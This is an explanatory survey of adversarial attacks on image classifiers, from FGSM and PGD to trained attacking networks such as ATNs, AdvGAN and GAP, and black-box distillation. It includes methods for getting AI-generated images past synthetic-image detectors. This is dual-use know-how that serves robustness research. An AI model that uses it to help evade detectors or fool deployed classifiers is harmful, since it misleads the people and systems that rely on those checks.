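# Neural networks trained to fool image classifiers, and whether people can see the changes

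## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network can learn to alter photographs so that another network mislabels them, without anyone knowing which features the second network relies on. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) froze the weights of a trained image classifier and placed a new network in front of it. They then trained the new network until its output images still resembled the originals but the classifier gave them a wrong label chosen beforehand. The training images needed no correct labels, because the training signal came from the classifier's own outputs before and after the change, and from the error passed back through its frozen weights. Attacking networks of this kind, usually called generators, remain in use, and the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) benchmarks a family of them.

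The weakness that the recipe exploits was already well known by then. Understanding it requires a rough idea of what a classifier computes.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, for a total of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a range of 0 to 1.

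The network multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through many layers to produce one score, or logit, per class. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People treat these numbers as class probabilities, and the class with the largest one becomes the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lays out the standard notation for the softmax step. For ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of this research, there are 1,000 classes.

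In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper behind AlexNet, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a neural network as a differentiable function of its input. Training uses the loss, which measures how badly the output misses the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

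An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the image instead. The result is another list of 150,528 numbers, one per pixel value. Each number's sign shows whether slightly increasing that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how steeply the loss would change. Backpropagation computes this gradient as well as the one used in training, so an attacker needs about as much computation as one training step on one image. The gradient doesn't explain why changing a particular pixel value raises the loss.

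### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used this gradient to search for the image closest to a given photograph that a network would put in a chosen wrong class. Solving that exactly is hard, so, as Carlini and Wagner describe the method, Szegedy's team minimised the squared distance from the original, times a constant, plus the loss for the wrong label. They repeated the search with different constants to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. With this method, they altered a set of photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly so that it labelled every one "ostrich". By eye, the original and altered versions looked the same.

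In an important control experiment, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random (Gaussian) noise of the same size on networks that read handwritten digits. The adversarial changes caused errors on 100% of the images, while the noise caused errors on about 2%. These networks were therefore fragile only to changes in particular directions, which random noise almost never hits but which can be found quickly using the gradient. Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of the altered images fooled other networks that had played no part in making them.

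*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, dates early instances of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies in 2004 of how to fool linear spam filters. It credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a gradient-based attack in 2013. The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy and colleagues.

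### One step along the gradient

The search of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single line, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value, +1 or −1, and discards its size. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. The best-known example is a panda that the network GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after the change. That change was unusually small for this field. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that it is smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image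 file, so such a file could not store it.

Why should so small a change do anything? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a linear model, and the arithmetic is worth doing once. Take the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "dog" while a negative total means "cat". Suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring sign. Now shift every value by 2/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift moves the score by only 0.00008 or so, but they all push the same way:

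150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

No pixel has changed visibly, but if the score started at −5, it is now 6.8. Under the usual logistic formula, the probability of "dog" has risen from 0.7% to 99.9%. In Goodfellow and colleagues' general formula, the score moves by ε (the change to each pixel) times the average weight size times the number of inputs. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same. For a 28-by-28 grey digit with the same average weight size and the same change per pixel, the score would move by only 0.06.

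The same sum explains the noise experiment. If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down, the effects mostly cancel. The remainder grows with the square root of the number of inputs and is typically about 0.03 in this example, some 400 times smaller than when the changes are coordinated.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the linear case on real data, using a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack pattern is just the sign of each weight, yet a person looking at it would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s. Because this is true even of a classifier so simple and entirely open to inspection, it is some evidence that an attacker is not handicapped by ignorance of features.

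Deep networks are not linear, though, and the toy linear model explains the panda example less well than it first seemed to. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Many modern networks are made of many flat pieces joined at creases, so one can count the creases along a line from an image to its adversarial version. If the linear explanation were exactly right, both images would lie on the same flat piece. They did not, and the line in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more creases than a line in a random direction. It is probably still true that many small changes can add up to a large one, as long as the gradient remains a reasonably good guide over a short distance.

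### Many small steps

If the surface bends, a slope measured at the start becomes a poor guide by the end of a long step. The remedy is to take short steps and measure again after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this repeated version of FGSM, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

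xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit after every step. Mądry and colleagues started from random points within the allowed range, and for a handful of small test images they restarted the procedure 100,000 times each. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses and no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still evaluates ImageNet classifiers with 100 steps of PGD, alongside a standard test called AutoAttack.

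Repeating the step makes the attack more effective. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had an accuracy of 81.5% on clean images, 17.1% under FGSM and 2.0% under ten steps of PGD with the same ε of 0.1. On a 0-to-1 scale, that ε is about 25 intensity levels out of 255, which is large, although the paper calls such perturbations minimal. Taking a larger single step does not have the same effect as repeating it. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites ImageNet error rates under FGSM of around 63–69% for every ε from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. FGSM takes little compute and today serves mainly as a minimum test. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats a model that fails it as not robust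 in any meaningful sense.

### Measuring a change and counting a success

The ε in these formulas is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. It limits the L-infinity distance between two images, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some attacks instead use L0, the number of pixels altered.

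These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 150,528 values by 2/255, as in the worked example, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.008 and an L2 distance of about 3.0. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 distance of only 1.7. The white pixel is the smaller change by L2, though a viewer would be far more likely to spot it. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

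Most research on attacking networks uses L-infinity, with a limit, ε, that depends on the purpose. Tests of hardened ImageNet classifiers commonly allow 4/255. Studies of transfer, in which an image made to fool one model is tried on another, usually allow 16/255. Older papers give ε on different scales, so their values can't always be compared directly. For example, the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits is about 64/255.

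An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific one. In a targeted FGSM attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it. Targeted attacks are harder, and a successful one is more significant. ImageNet has classes as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", so an untargeted attack may succeed just by changing the label from one breed of retriever to another.

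Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights. FGSM and PGD as written above need the weights to compute the gradient. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and may see its confidence scores or only a final label. Grey-box access covers the cases between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption for an outsider attacking a commercial service, but researchers make it to test against the worst case.

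The attack success rate is the share of eligible images on which the attack changes the decision as intended, but definitions of "eligible" differ. Baluja and Fischer left out images that the classifier already placed in the target class, since those needed no attack. Others count only the images that the classifier originally got right. For the ResNet-50 figures above, the error rate under FGSM is 83%, but 18.5% of the images were already wrong before the attack. Of the images that the network had labelled correctly, the attack changed the decision on at least 79%. Both figures are correct, but comparing an 83% calculated the first way in one paper with a 79% calculated the second way in another doesn't show which attack is stronger.

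A high success rate also does not imply a large change. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, found that white-box attacks succeeded 93–94% of the time on convolutional networks and at least 99.5% of the time on vision transformers (a newer design). These rates hardly changed as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. This is partly because rates above 99.5% have little room to rise, but the black-box rates on the convolutional networks were nearly as flat at 76–79%, so a ceiling cannot be the full explanation.

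### Three questions about people

Papers routinely call adversarial changes "imperceptible", but the term conflates three separate questions: whether a person notices that something has changed, whether they still name the object correctly, and whether the change influences their judgement, whether or not they notice it.

Some changes that fool an image classifier are invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner could make an ImageNet classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Other changes are noticeable, but people can still name the object. Goodfellow and colleagues visibly altered digits by 64 steps out of 255, and people still read them without difficulty. Elsayed and colleagues chose a budget of 32 steps for their experiment on human viewers because it was large enough to notice on a screen but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the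 right animal or vegetable.

Influence on people's judgements is harder to measure, because someone who answers "cat" for both the original and the altered image may have come closer to answering "dog" for the altered one. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed it with a burst of visual noise, and made people choose between two labels. In one condition, neither label was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". Accuracy could not be measured in that condition, only which label people favoured. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question with subtler changes, of the kind a viewer might well dismiss as an imaging artefact.

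Elsayed and colleagues also object to defining adversarial examples as imperceptibly altered images. Under that definition, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible, because changing what a person takes an image to be changes what they perceive. They instead count an altered image as misclassified if its new label differs from the one people gave the original. This assumes that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. A limit on pixel changes (epsilon) can't guarantee that, so experiments with viewers are needed to find out how people see the altered image.

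## How a neural network is trained to fool a classifier

FGSM and PGD work on one image at a time, so each new photograph needs fresh gradients from the target classifier. Baluja and Fischer proposed computing the gradients only during training and storing the result in the weights of a second network. They compare this with a then-recent change in artistic style transfer. In 2015 Gatys and colleagues restyled a photograph by running gradient descent on its pixels, and a year later Ulyanov and colleagues trained a network that did roughly the same job in a single pass.

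### The training loop

An attacking network takes an image x and outputs an image x′ of the same size. The target classifier, with its weights frozen, then takes x′ and outputs class probabilities. A loss function gives a single number that is low when x′ resembles x and the classifier gives the output the attacker wants.

Training has to find out how each weight θ of the attacking network affects that number. Backpropagation does so with the chain rule:

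∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂θ

The first factor is a gradient with respect to the pixels of the altered image. It is computed largely as in FGSM or PGD, by propagating the error backwards through the classifier to the image. FGSM and PGD then change the pixels directly. Here, the second factor extends the calculation to the weights of the network that produced those pixels. The optimiser adjusts these weights slightly, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and moves on to the next batch of images.

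The attacker doesn't need to know which features the classifier looks for. The gradient gives a direction in which to change each pixel value, and the attacking network learns to reproduce the directions that worked across many images. Someone who can't tell a husky from a malamute could therefore train a network to make the classifier mistake one for the other. The attacker does need the classifier's weights, because the error has to travel back through them, so this basic version of the loop is a white-box attack during training. Once trained, the attacking network runs without the classifier.

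The loss must measure both the classifier's output and how closely the altered image resembles the original. Without the resemblance term, the attacking network could ignore its input and produce the same picture of a zebra every time. With only that term, the best solution would be to copy the input unchanged.

### The ATN loss

Baluja and Fischer named their attacking network an Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN). Its loss, added up over the training images, is:

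β · L_X(x′, x) + L_Y(f(x′), r(f(x), t))

Here f is the classifier and t is the class that the attacker wants. L_X is the distance between the two images, and L_Y is the distance between two lists of class probabilities; Baluja and Fischer used L2 for both. β controls how heavily changes to the image are penalized. The reranking function, r, produces the target output for the classifier.

The simplest r would set the target class's probability to 1 and all others to 0, but that is a bigger change than the attack needs. Baluja and Fischer instead start from the classifier's output probabilities for the unaltered image, replace the target class's value with α times the largest value, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The constant α must be greater than 1, and they set it to 1.5.

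Suppose that the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", and the attacker wants "fox". The value for "fox" is replaced with 1.5 times the largest value, or 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. Dividing each value by the new total, 1.95, gives about 0.36 for "cat", 0.10 for "dog" and 0.54 for "fox". "Fox" now leads, but "cat" is still 3.5 times as probable as "dog". The attacker hopes that an output so close to the original requires only a small change to the image.

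The desired output is based on the classifier's output for the original photograph, whether or not that output is correct, so the network can be trained on any large set of unlabeled photographs.

### What the ATNs did to digits and photographs

Baluja and Fischer first attacked a classifier that read handwritten digits with 98.6% accuracy. They tried three designs of attacking network at three values of β, and trained a separate network for each of the ten target digits, for 90 networks in all. The table gives the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target digit, averaged over the ten target digits.

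| Design of the attacking network | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional layers, then a fully connected one | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional layers, then layers that enlarge the image again | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

In every row, the success rate rises as the penalty for changing the image shrinks. The reranking function also worked as intended. When an attack succeeded, the classifier ranked the original digit second 92% to 98% of the time.

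As β fell, the altered digits looked less like the originals. They stayed closest at the highest β, but some attacks then failed altogether, and Baluja and Fischer could not find a 0 that the classifier would label as a 1. The changes typically darkened patches of light pen strokes. The background stayed empty, without the speckle that earlier attacks tended to leave.

One of their side experiments shows that a higher success rate can come with less recognizable images. They passed 1,000 digits through all ten ATNs, first separately, with each network altering the original image, and then in a chain, with each network altering the previous one's output. All ten attacks succeeded on 283 digits in the separate test and on 741 in the chain. But each pass through the chain faded the digits further, and by the ninth most were unrecognizable.

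For photographs, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, then one of the best ImageNet classifiers. They trained 20 networks, one for each combination of five set-ups and four target classes (binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra). They trained each one on about 128,000 images, a tenth of the ImageNet training set. Training took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier.

Three of the set-ups redrew the whole image, and on 1,000 test photographs they produced the target label 57% to 92% of the time. The other two only added a perturbation to the original. They produced the target label 43% to 86% of the time for three of the target classes, but only 0.2% and 0.0% of the time for "volcano". This is odd because Baluja and Fischer had used "volcano" to tune the training settings. They don't explain the failure, which suggests that this kind of training was still rather unreliable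 in 2017.

The redrawing networks tended to concentrate their changes around edges, an unplanned result of the loss. They shrink the image internally and enlarge it again, so they can't reproduce sharp edges exactly. The image distance is therefore already high around edges, and an adversarial change there adds little to it. In one picture of a dog, the sky stayed nearly clean while the changes gathered around the outline of the dog's face. In another, a few orange dots on a dog's face were enough to make the classifier label the image "volcano". The perturbation-only networks kept more of each photograph intact, but they mostly added nearly the same pattern to every image.

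### Adding a discriminator

An L2 distance is a crude stand-in for "looks like the original". Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, replaced part of that job with a third network. Their method, AdvGAN, borrows from the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In AdvGAN the attacking network G outputs a perturbation G(x), which the method adds to the image x. The sum goes to both the discriminator and the frozen target classifier, and the loss has three parts:

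L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

For L_adv, the fooling loss, Xiao and colleagues used a form from Carlini and Wagner. It equals the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, or zero if that difference is negative. Once the target class has the highest logit, L_adv is zero, so making the classifier more confident in its error does not reduce this loss further.

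L_GAN is calculated from the output of the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is unaltered. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to lower this probability for altered images and the attacking network's weights to raise it.

L_hinge limits the size of the perturbation G(x). It equals max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which is zero until the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds a chosen bound c and then grows with the excess. The constants α and β weight the terms, and this α is unrelated to the one in the ATN's reranking function.

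Xiao and colleagues' method needs slightly more information than an ATN. It uses class labels, which an ATN does not, because they drew the discriminator's real images from the true class of the image under attack.

The researchers removed parts of the attack and repeated it on handwritten digits to find out what each part contributes. No pixel value could change by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 77 steps out of 255. With the fooling loss and a plain L2 penalty, a combination that resembles the ATN's loss, the attack succeeded 86.2% of the time. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised the success rate to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

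The first gain comes from the hinge, which penalizes only changes larger than c, whereas a plain penalty applies to every change, however small. The second gain is more surprising, since the discriminator is there to improve the images' appearance and might be expected to make fooling the classifier harder. The discriminator may not help in general. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, also tried combining a fooling loss with a discriminator's loss and got worse results, but they were looking for a single pattern to add to all images, which is a different problem.

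In white-box tests, AdvGAN had a success rate of 97.9% on a digit classifier, and 94.7% and 99.3% on two classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It also succeeded on all 100 larger photographs in the style of ImageNet, each with a random wrong label as its target, while changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. The sample was small, but the test was demanding because the attack had to produce a specific wrong label within a tight limit.

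### Does it help to look inside the classifier?

The attacking networks described so far receive only the image. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) instead uses what the classifier computes internally, which is the nearest thing to giving the attacking network information about features. The network builds the altered image from the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, joined to a list of random numbers, instead of from the original image. The success rates were 98.4% on digits and 97.2% and 99.92% on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, up to 2.5 percentage points above AdvGAN's.

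The comparison somewhat favors the newer method, AdvGAN++, because any wrong label counts as a success for it, whereas Xiao and colleagues concentrated on targeted attacks, which are harder. AdvGAN++ is also less convenient, since the attacker must run part of the target classifier on every new image to obtain the features.

Baluja and Fischer had already tried a milder version, in which their digit ATNs received the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer as well as the image. The success rate rose in five of the nine settings and fell in four, with most changes under 3 points. The only consistent benefit was that the original digit ranked second more often. So direct access to the classifier's internal features adds little to what the gradients already supply during training.

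### Fixing the size of the change

Neither β in the ATN loss nor the hinge in AdvGAN guarantees anything about a particular image. Both make large changes expensive, and the attacking network can still spend heavily where that pays. Poursaeed and colleagues' method, Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), builds the limit into the calculation instead. The attacking network outputs a raw perturbation, and the method multiplies all of it by

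min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖)

where ‖G(x)‖ is the size of the raw perturbation, in L-infinity or L2, and ε is the perturbation budget. Take a budget of 10 steps out of 255. If the largest change in the raw perturbation is 25 steps, the factor is 0.4, and every change shrinks to 40% of its size. If the largest change is 6 steps, the factor is 1 and nothing happens. PGD's projection, by contrast, cuts back only the values that exceed the budget, which flattens the peaks of the pattern. GAP's scaling keeps the pattern's shape. The method then adds the result to the image, clips any pixel value that has left the valid range, and passes the image to the frozen classifier.

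Because the size of the change is fixed in advance, the loss includes only the fooling term. For a targeted attack, Poursaeed and colleagues used the logarithm of the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the desired class. The cross-entropy here is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that class. For an untargeted attack, they either pushed the output away from the correct label or pulled it towards the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image. Both versions gave competitive results, and the second doesn't require labels.

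In tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, GAP's untargeted attack changed the label that the classifier Inception-v3 gave to 85.3% of images with a budget of 7 steps out of 255, 98.3% with 10 and 99.5% with 13. VGG-16, an older classifier, was fooled less often, on 66.9%, 80.8% and 88.5% of images. These figures count every image whose label changed, including those the classifier had already mislabeled before the attack. Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a budget of 10 steps succeeded on 89.1% of images on average over ten randomly chosen target classes.

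### Imitating a photo filter

The image term in the loss can compare the output with a filtered version of the photograph instead of the original. People are used to photographs with more contrast or brighter shadows and don't usually take such edits for an attack. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro used this approach in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* to train FilterFool, a small convolutional network. The attack is unrestricted, meaning that it sets no limit on how much the pixels may change, as long as the image changes roughly as an ordinary filter would change it.

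FilterFool also uses a different fooling loss. It sorts ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs (130 labels), birds and vehicles. The loss adds up the positive logits of every label in the original label's group and subtracts the largest logit outside that group. Changing the label from one dog breed to another therefore doesn't count as a success. A repeated version of FGSM changed the ResNet-50 classifier's label on every test image, but only 40.5% of the new labels belonged to another group. FilterFool scored nearly 100% on both measures. The filters alone were much less effective, and one that brightens dark areas changed the label on 6% of images.

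FilterFool uses the same training loop as the ATN but, unlike the ATN, has to be trained again for each image. The loop runs for up to 3,000 iterations, until the classifier errs and the output is close enough to the filtered photograph. The network is used only to shape the perturbation for that one image.

### What the speed costs

Xiao and colleagues compared how long different attacks take to alter 1,000 images. AdvGAN took under 0.01 seconds, FGSM 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation-based attack like Carlini and Wagner's more than three hours. AdvGAN's time excludes training, and they do not report how long that took.

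The optimisation attack takes about 11 seconds per image, so if training AdvGAN took one hour, using it would save time overall after about 330 images. FGSM takes only 0.00006 seconds per image, so AdvGAN would have to attack at least 60 million images to make up the same hour. An attacking network is therefore worth training instead of using FGSM only if its attacks work better.

Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) did this accounting with measured times in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*. They attacked detectors, which are classifiers meant to catch AI-generated images by labeling each image "real" or "fake". Their attacking network, Tricker, takes a generated image and outputs a changed version meant to be classified as real. Its loss is nearly the same as that of the ATN from nine years earlier, with one weighted term for the detector's output and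 another for the distance between the original and changed images. The network has about 8 million parameters and was trained on 4,000 images from a single image generator.

Training Tricker against a detector called D³ took about 9,600 seconds. Once trained, Tricker needed 0.013 seconds per image, while MIG, a per-image attack that follows gradients over many steps, needed 15.78. Dividing the training time by the time saved per image gives 608, the number of images at which the two methods take the same total time. For GramNet, a lightweight detector whose gradients take little compute, training took about 2,800 seconds, but MIG needed only 0.37 seconds per image, so that number rose to 7,956. Across the four detectors, training averaged just under two and a half hours on a single graphics card.

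It is therefore worth training a network to get thousands of pictures past a detector, but not a few dozen. Switching to a different target class also takes more work with a trained network. Each ATN aims at a single class, so an attacker who wanted to be able to reach any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels would have to train 1,000 ATNs. With PGD, the attacker only has to change the label in the formula.

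Published speeds also call for some caution. Poursaeed and colleagues report that GAP takes 0.28 milliseconds per image, but 336 milliseconds for street scenes with roughly six times as many pixels. Tricker's 13 milliseconds, on much newer hardware, is probably a better guide to how long such a network takes on an ordinary photograph.

Despite its speed, Tricker was also strong in the white-box setting. The detectors caught about 90% of the generated images before the attack and 0.71% after it. They caught 1.56% after MIG, 2.9% after PGD, and 0.35% after MuMoDIG, a refinement of MIG.

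### What has changed since 2017

Awad and colleagues also compared three attacking networks of about the same size: a plain convolutional one, one with shortcut connections between layers, and one that also had attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image to each other. With a low weight on the image distance, all three fooled the detector nearly 100% of the time by their third pass through the training data. They differed in how faithfully they reproduced the picture, and the plain one was clearly the worst. A higher weight on the image distance held the success rate down to about 82%. This is the same trade-off between fooling the network and preserving the image that β set in the ATN experiments. A better architecture seems mainly to reduce the distortion needed for a given success rate.

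Most other recent work has changed what the loss measures. The attacks above all use the classifier's final output, while several newer designs use the output of a middle layer. This output forms a feature map, which records where in the image each internal feature responds. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* describes a number of these designs. Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP) trains the attacking network to push the feature map of the altered image as far as possible from that of the original. The training needs no label or target class, because changing the feature map is enough to make the classifier assign the wrong label. The Dual Self-supervised ViT features Attack (DSVA) moves further from classification by taking its features from DINO and MAE, two vision models that learned from images without labels.

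*NAT* (2025) refines the feature approach. Earlier attacking networks, including LTP, often produced the same circular texture whatever the photograph. To address this, *NAT* trains a separate attacking network for each neuron, the unit that computes a single internal feature. The resulting patterns were far more varied.

The review also covers the Cross Domain Attack (CDTP), in which the attacking network trains on images such as paintings or cartoons and then works on ImageNet photographs. An attacker may therefore not need the classifier's training data, or even images that look much like it. Nearly all these designs are meant to fool classifiers other than the one used in training.

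### Searching inside an image generator

Another family of attacks also uses a network that papers call a "generator", so the two are easy to confuse. In this family, the network is an ordinary image generator, trained without the target classifier. The attacker searches among the images the generator can make for one that the classifier misclassifies.

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, worked out the idea with a GAN that makes images of a requested class. Such a generator g takes a class y and a list of random numbers z, the latent code, and returns an image. Different codes give different handwriting, say, for the same digit. Song and colleagues froze the generator as well as the classifier and ran gradient descent on z alone, with a loss of three terms:

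- minus the logarithm of the probability that the target classifier gives to the desired wrong class;
- a penalty on any number in z that moves more than ε from a random starting code;
- minus the logarithm of the probability that a second classifier, trained together with the generator, gives to the intended class y.

This ε keeps each search near its own starting point and does not limit changes to pixels. Without it, the searches might all end at the same image. The third term favours images that another classifier still assigns to the intended class.

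The safeguard isn't sufficient because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) objects, an image may satisfy the second classifier and still not look real to a person. If a perturbation is small, one can assume that the altered cat is still a cat, but an image made from scratch has no original, so nobody knows its true class until people have looked at it. Song and colleagues therefore showed every image to five paid workers and took the majority's answer as the truth. In one test they made 1,000 images of each digit, all of which the target classifier misread. The workers confirmed 86.6% as the intended digit for one classifier and 88.8% for another. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so the classifier was right not to read about half of those images as ones.

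To explain why the search should succeed, Song and colleagues apply the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues to the latent code, z, instead of the pixels. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in z, the effects of many small shifts in z add up, just as they do for small shifts in pixels. The resulting image looks different, however, because a shift in z alters the slant or thickness of a whole stroke.

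Unlike an ATN, this attack isn't trained against the target and stores nothing about it, so every adversarial example needs its own search and its own gradients. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) combines the two approaches. It takes a GAN already trained to make realistic images and continues training it against the target classifier. The GAN can then turn random numbers into an adversarial image in a single pass. Its 80% success rate was about the same as Song and colleagues'. If the classifier's owner retrains the classifier on the adversarial images found so far, a fixed generator may run out of new ones, but a generator that is still being trained can adapt.

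Newer attacks use diffusion models instead of a GAN. These models make an image by removing noise in many steps, and DiffAttack uses that denoising process to alter an image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) skips the denoising and uses only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The autoencoder's first half compresses a photograph into a latent code, and its second half turns the code back into a picture. The attack compresses the photograph, adjusts the code for 150 steps to raise a classifier's loss, and decodes the result. At each step it averages the loss over four random ways of resizing and cropping the picture, so that the effect survives ordinary processing. Every ten steps it smooths the accumulated change.

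Unlike Song and colleagues' method, this one starts from a real photograph, so the true class is known in advance. It trains no attacking network and instead runs a search for each image, which takes 38 seconds on average, compared with 68 for DiffAttack and about half a second for the fastest pixel-based attack in the comparison. Passing photographs through the autoencoder without any attack produced an average success rate of only 10.2%, so the search, not the compression, causes most of the errors.

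The attack has a nominal budget of 16 steps out of 255, but enforces it only through a penalty in the loss. Shaar and colleagues chose a penalty because cutting the picture back to the limit and compressing it again would disturb the code. Their image quality figures show that the penalty is weak. Any image within the budget would have a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match, of at least 24.0 decibels. Theirs averaged 22.3 in attacks on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps. Part of that change comes from the autoencoder, which can't reproduce a photograph exactly even without an attack. Varying the nominal budget from 4 to 32 steps changed the average success rate by less than half a percentage point.

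## Attacks when the classifier's inner workings are hidden

An outsider attacking a commercial service doesn't have the classifier's weights, which the training loop needs to compute the gradient. At best, the attacker can send in images and read the answers, so they have to get the gradient another way.

An attacker who can't see inside the target classifier can train the attacking network against a model the attacker owns. There are two main ways to get such a model. The attacker can train a copy of the target on the target's own answers, or use a surrogate, a separate classifier that has learned nothing from the target, and rely on the altered images to fool the target too. Baluja and Fischer also suggested training their attacking network, an adversarial transformation network (ATN), without a second model by rewarding it whenever its output fools the target and estimating a training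 gradient from the rewards, but they did not try this.

### Copying the target through its answers

Xiao and colleagues used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The attacker collects images that the target did not train on, sends each one to the target and records its output. The attacker then trains a new network to minimise

H(f(x), b(x))

where b is the target, f is the copy and H is the cross-entropy, which here measures how far the copy's output is from the target's. After that, the attacker freezes the copy and trains AdvGAN against it as though it were the target. Xiao and colleagues call this static distillation, because the copy no longer changes once the attack begins.

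In dynamic distillation, the copy and the attacking network take turns:

1. The attacker freezes the copy and trains the attacking network and the discriminator against it, with the usual AdvGAN loss.
2. The attacker freezes the attacking network, sends its altered images to the target, and trains the copy to match the target's answers on both the original and the altered images.

Each round starts from the weights that the previous round ended with. The table gives the attack success rates against the real target.

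| Target classifier | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digits, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digits, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

On CIFAR-10, static distillation failed almost completely, with a success rate of about 10%. An attack that did nothing would score about the same, unless Xiao and colleagues left out images already in the target class, which make up about a tenth of a ten-class test set. Dynamic distillation came within 18 percentage points of the rates AdvGAN reached with full access to the same two classifiers' weights.

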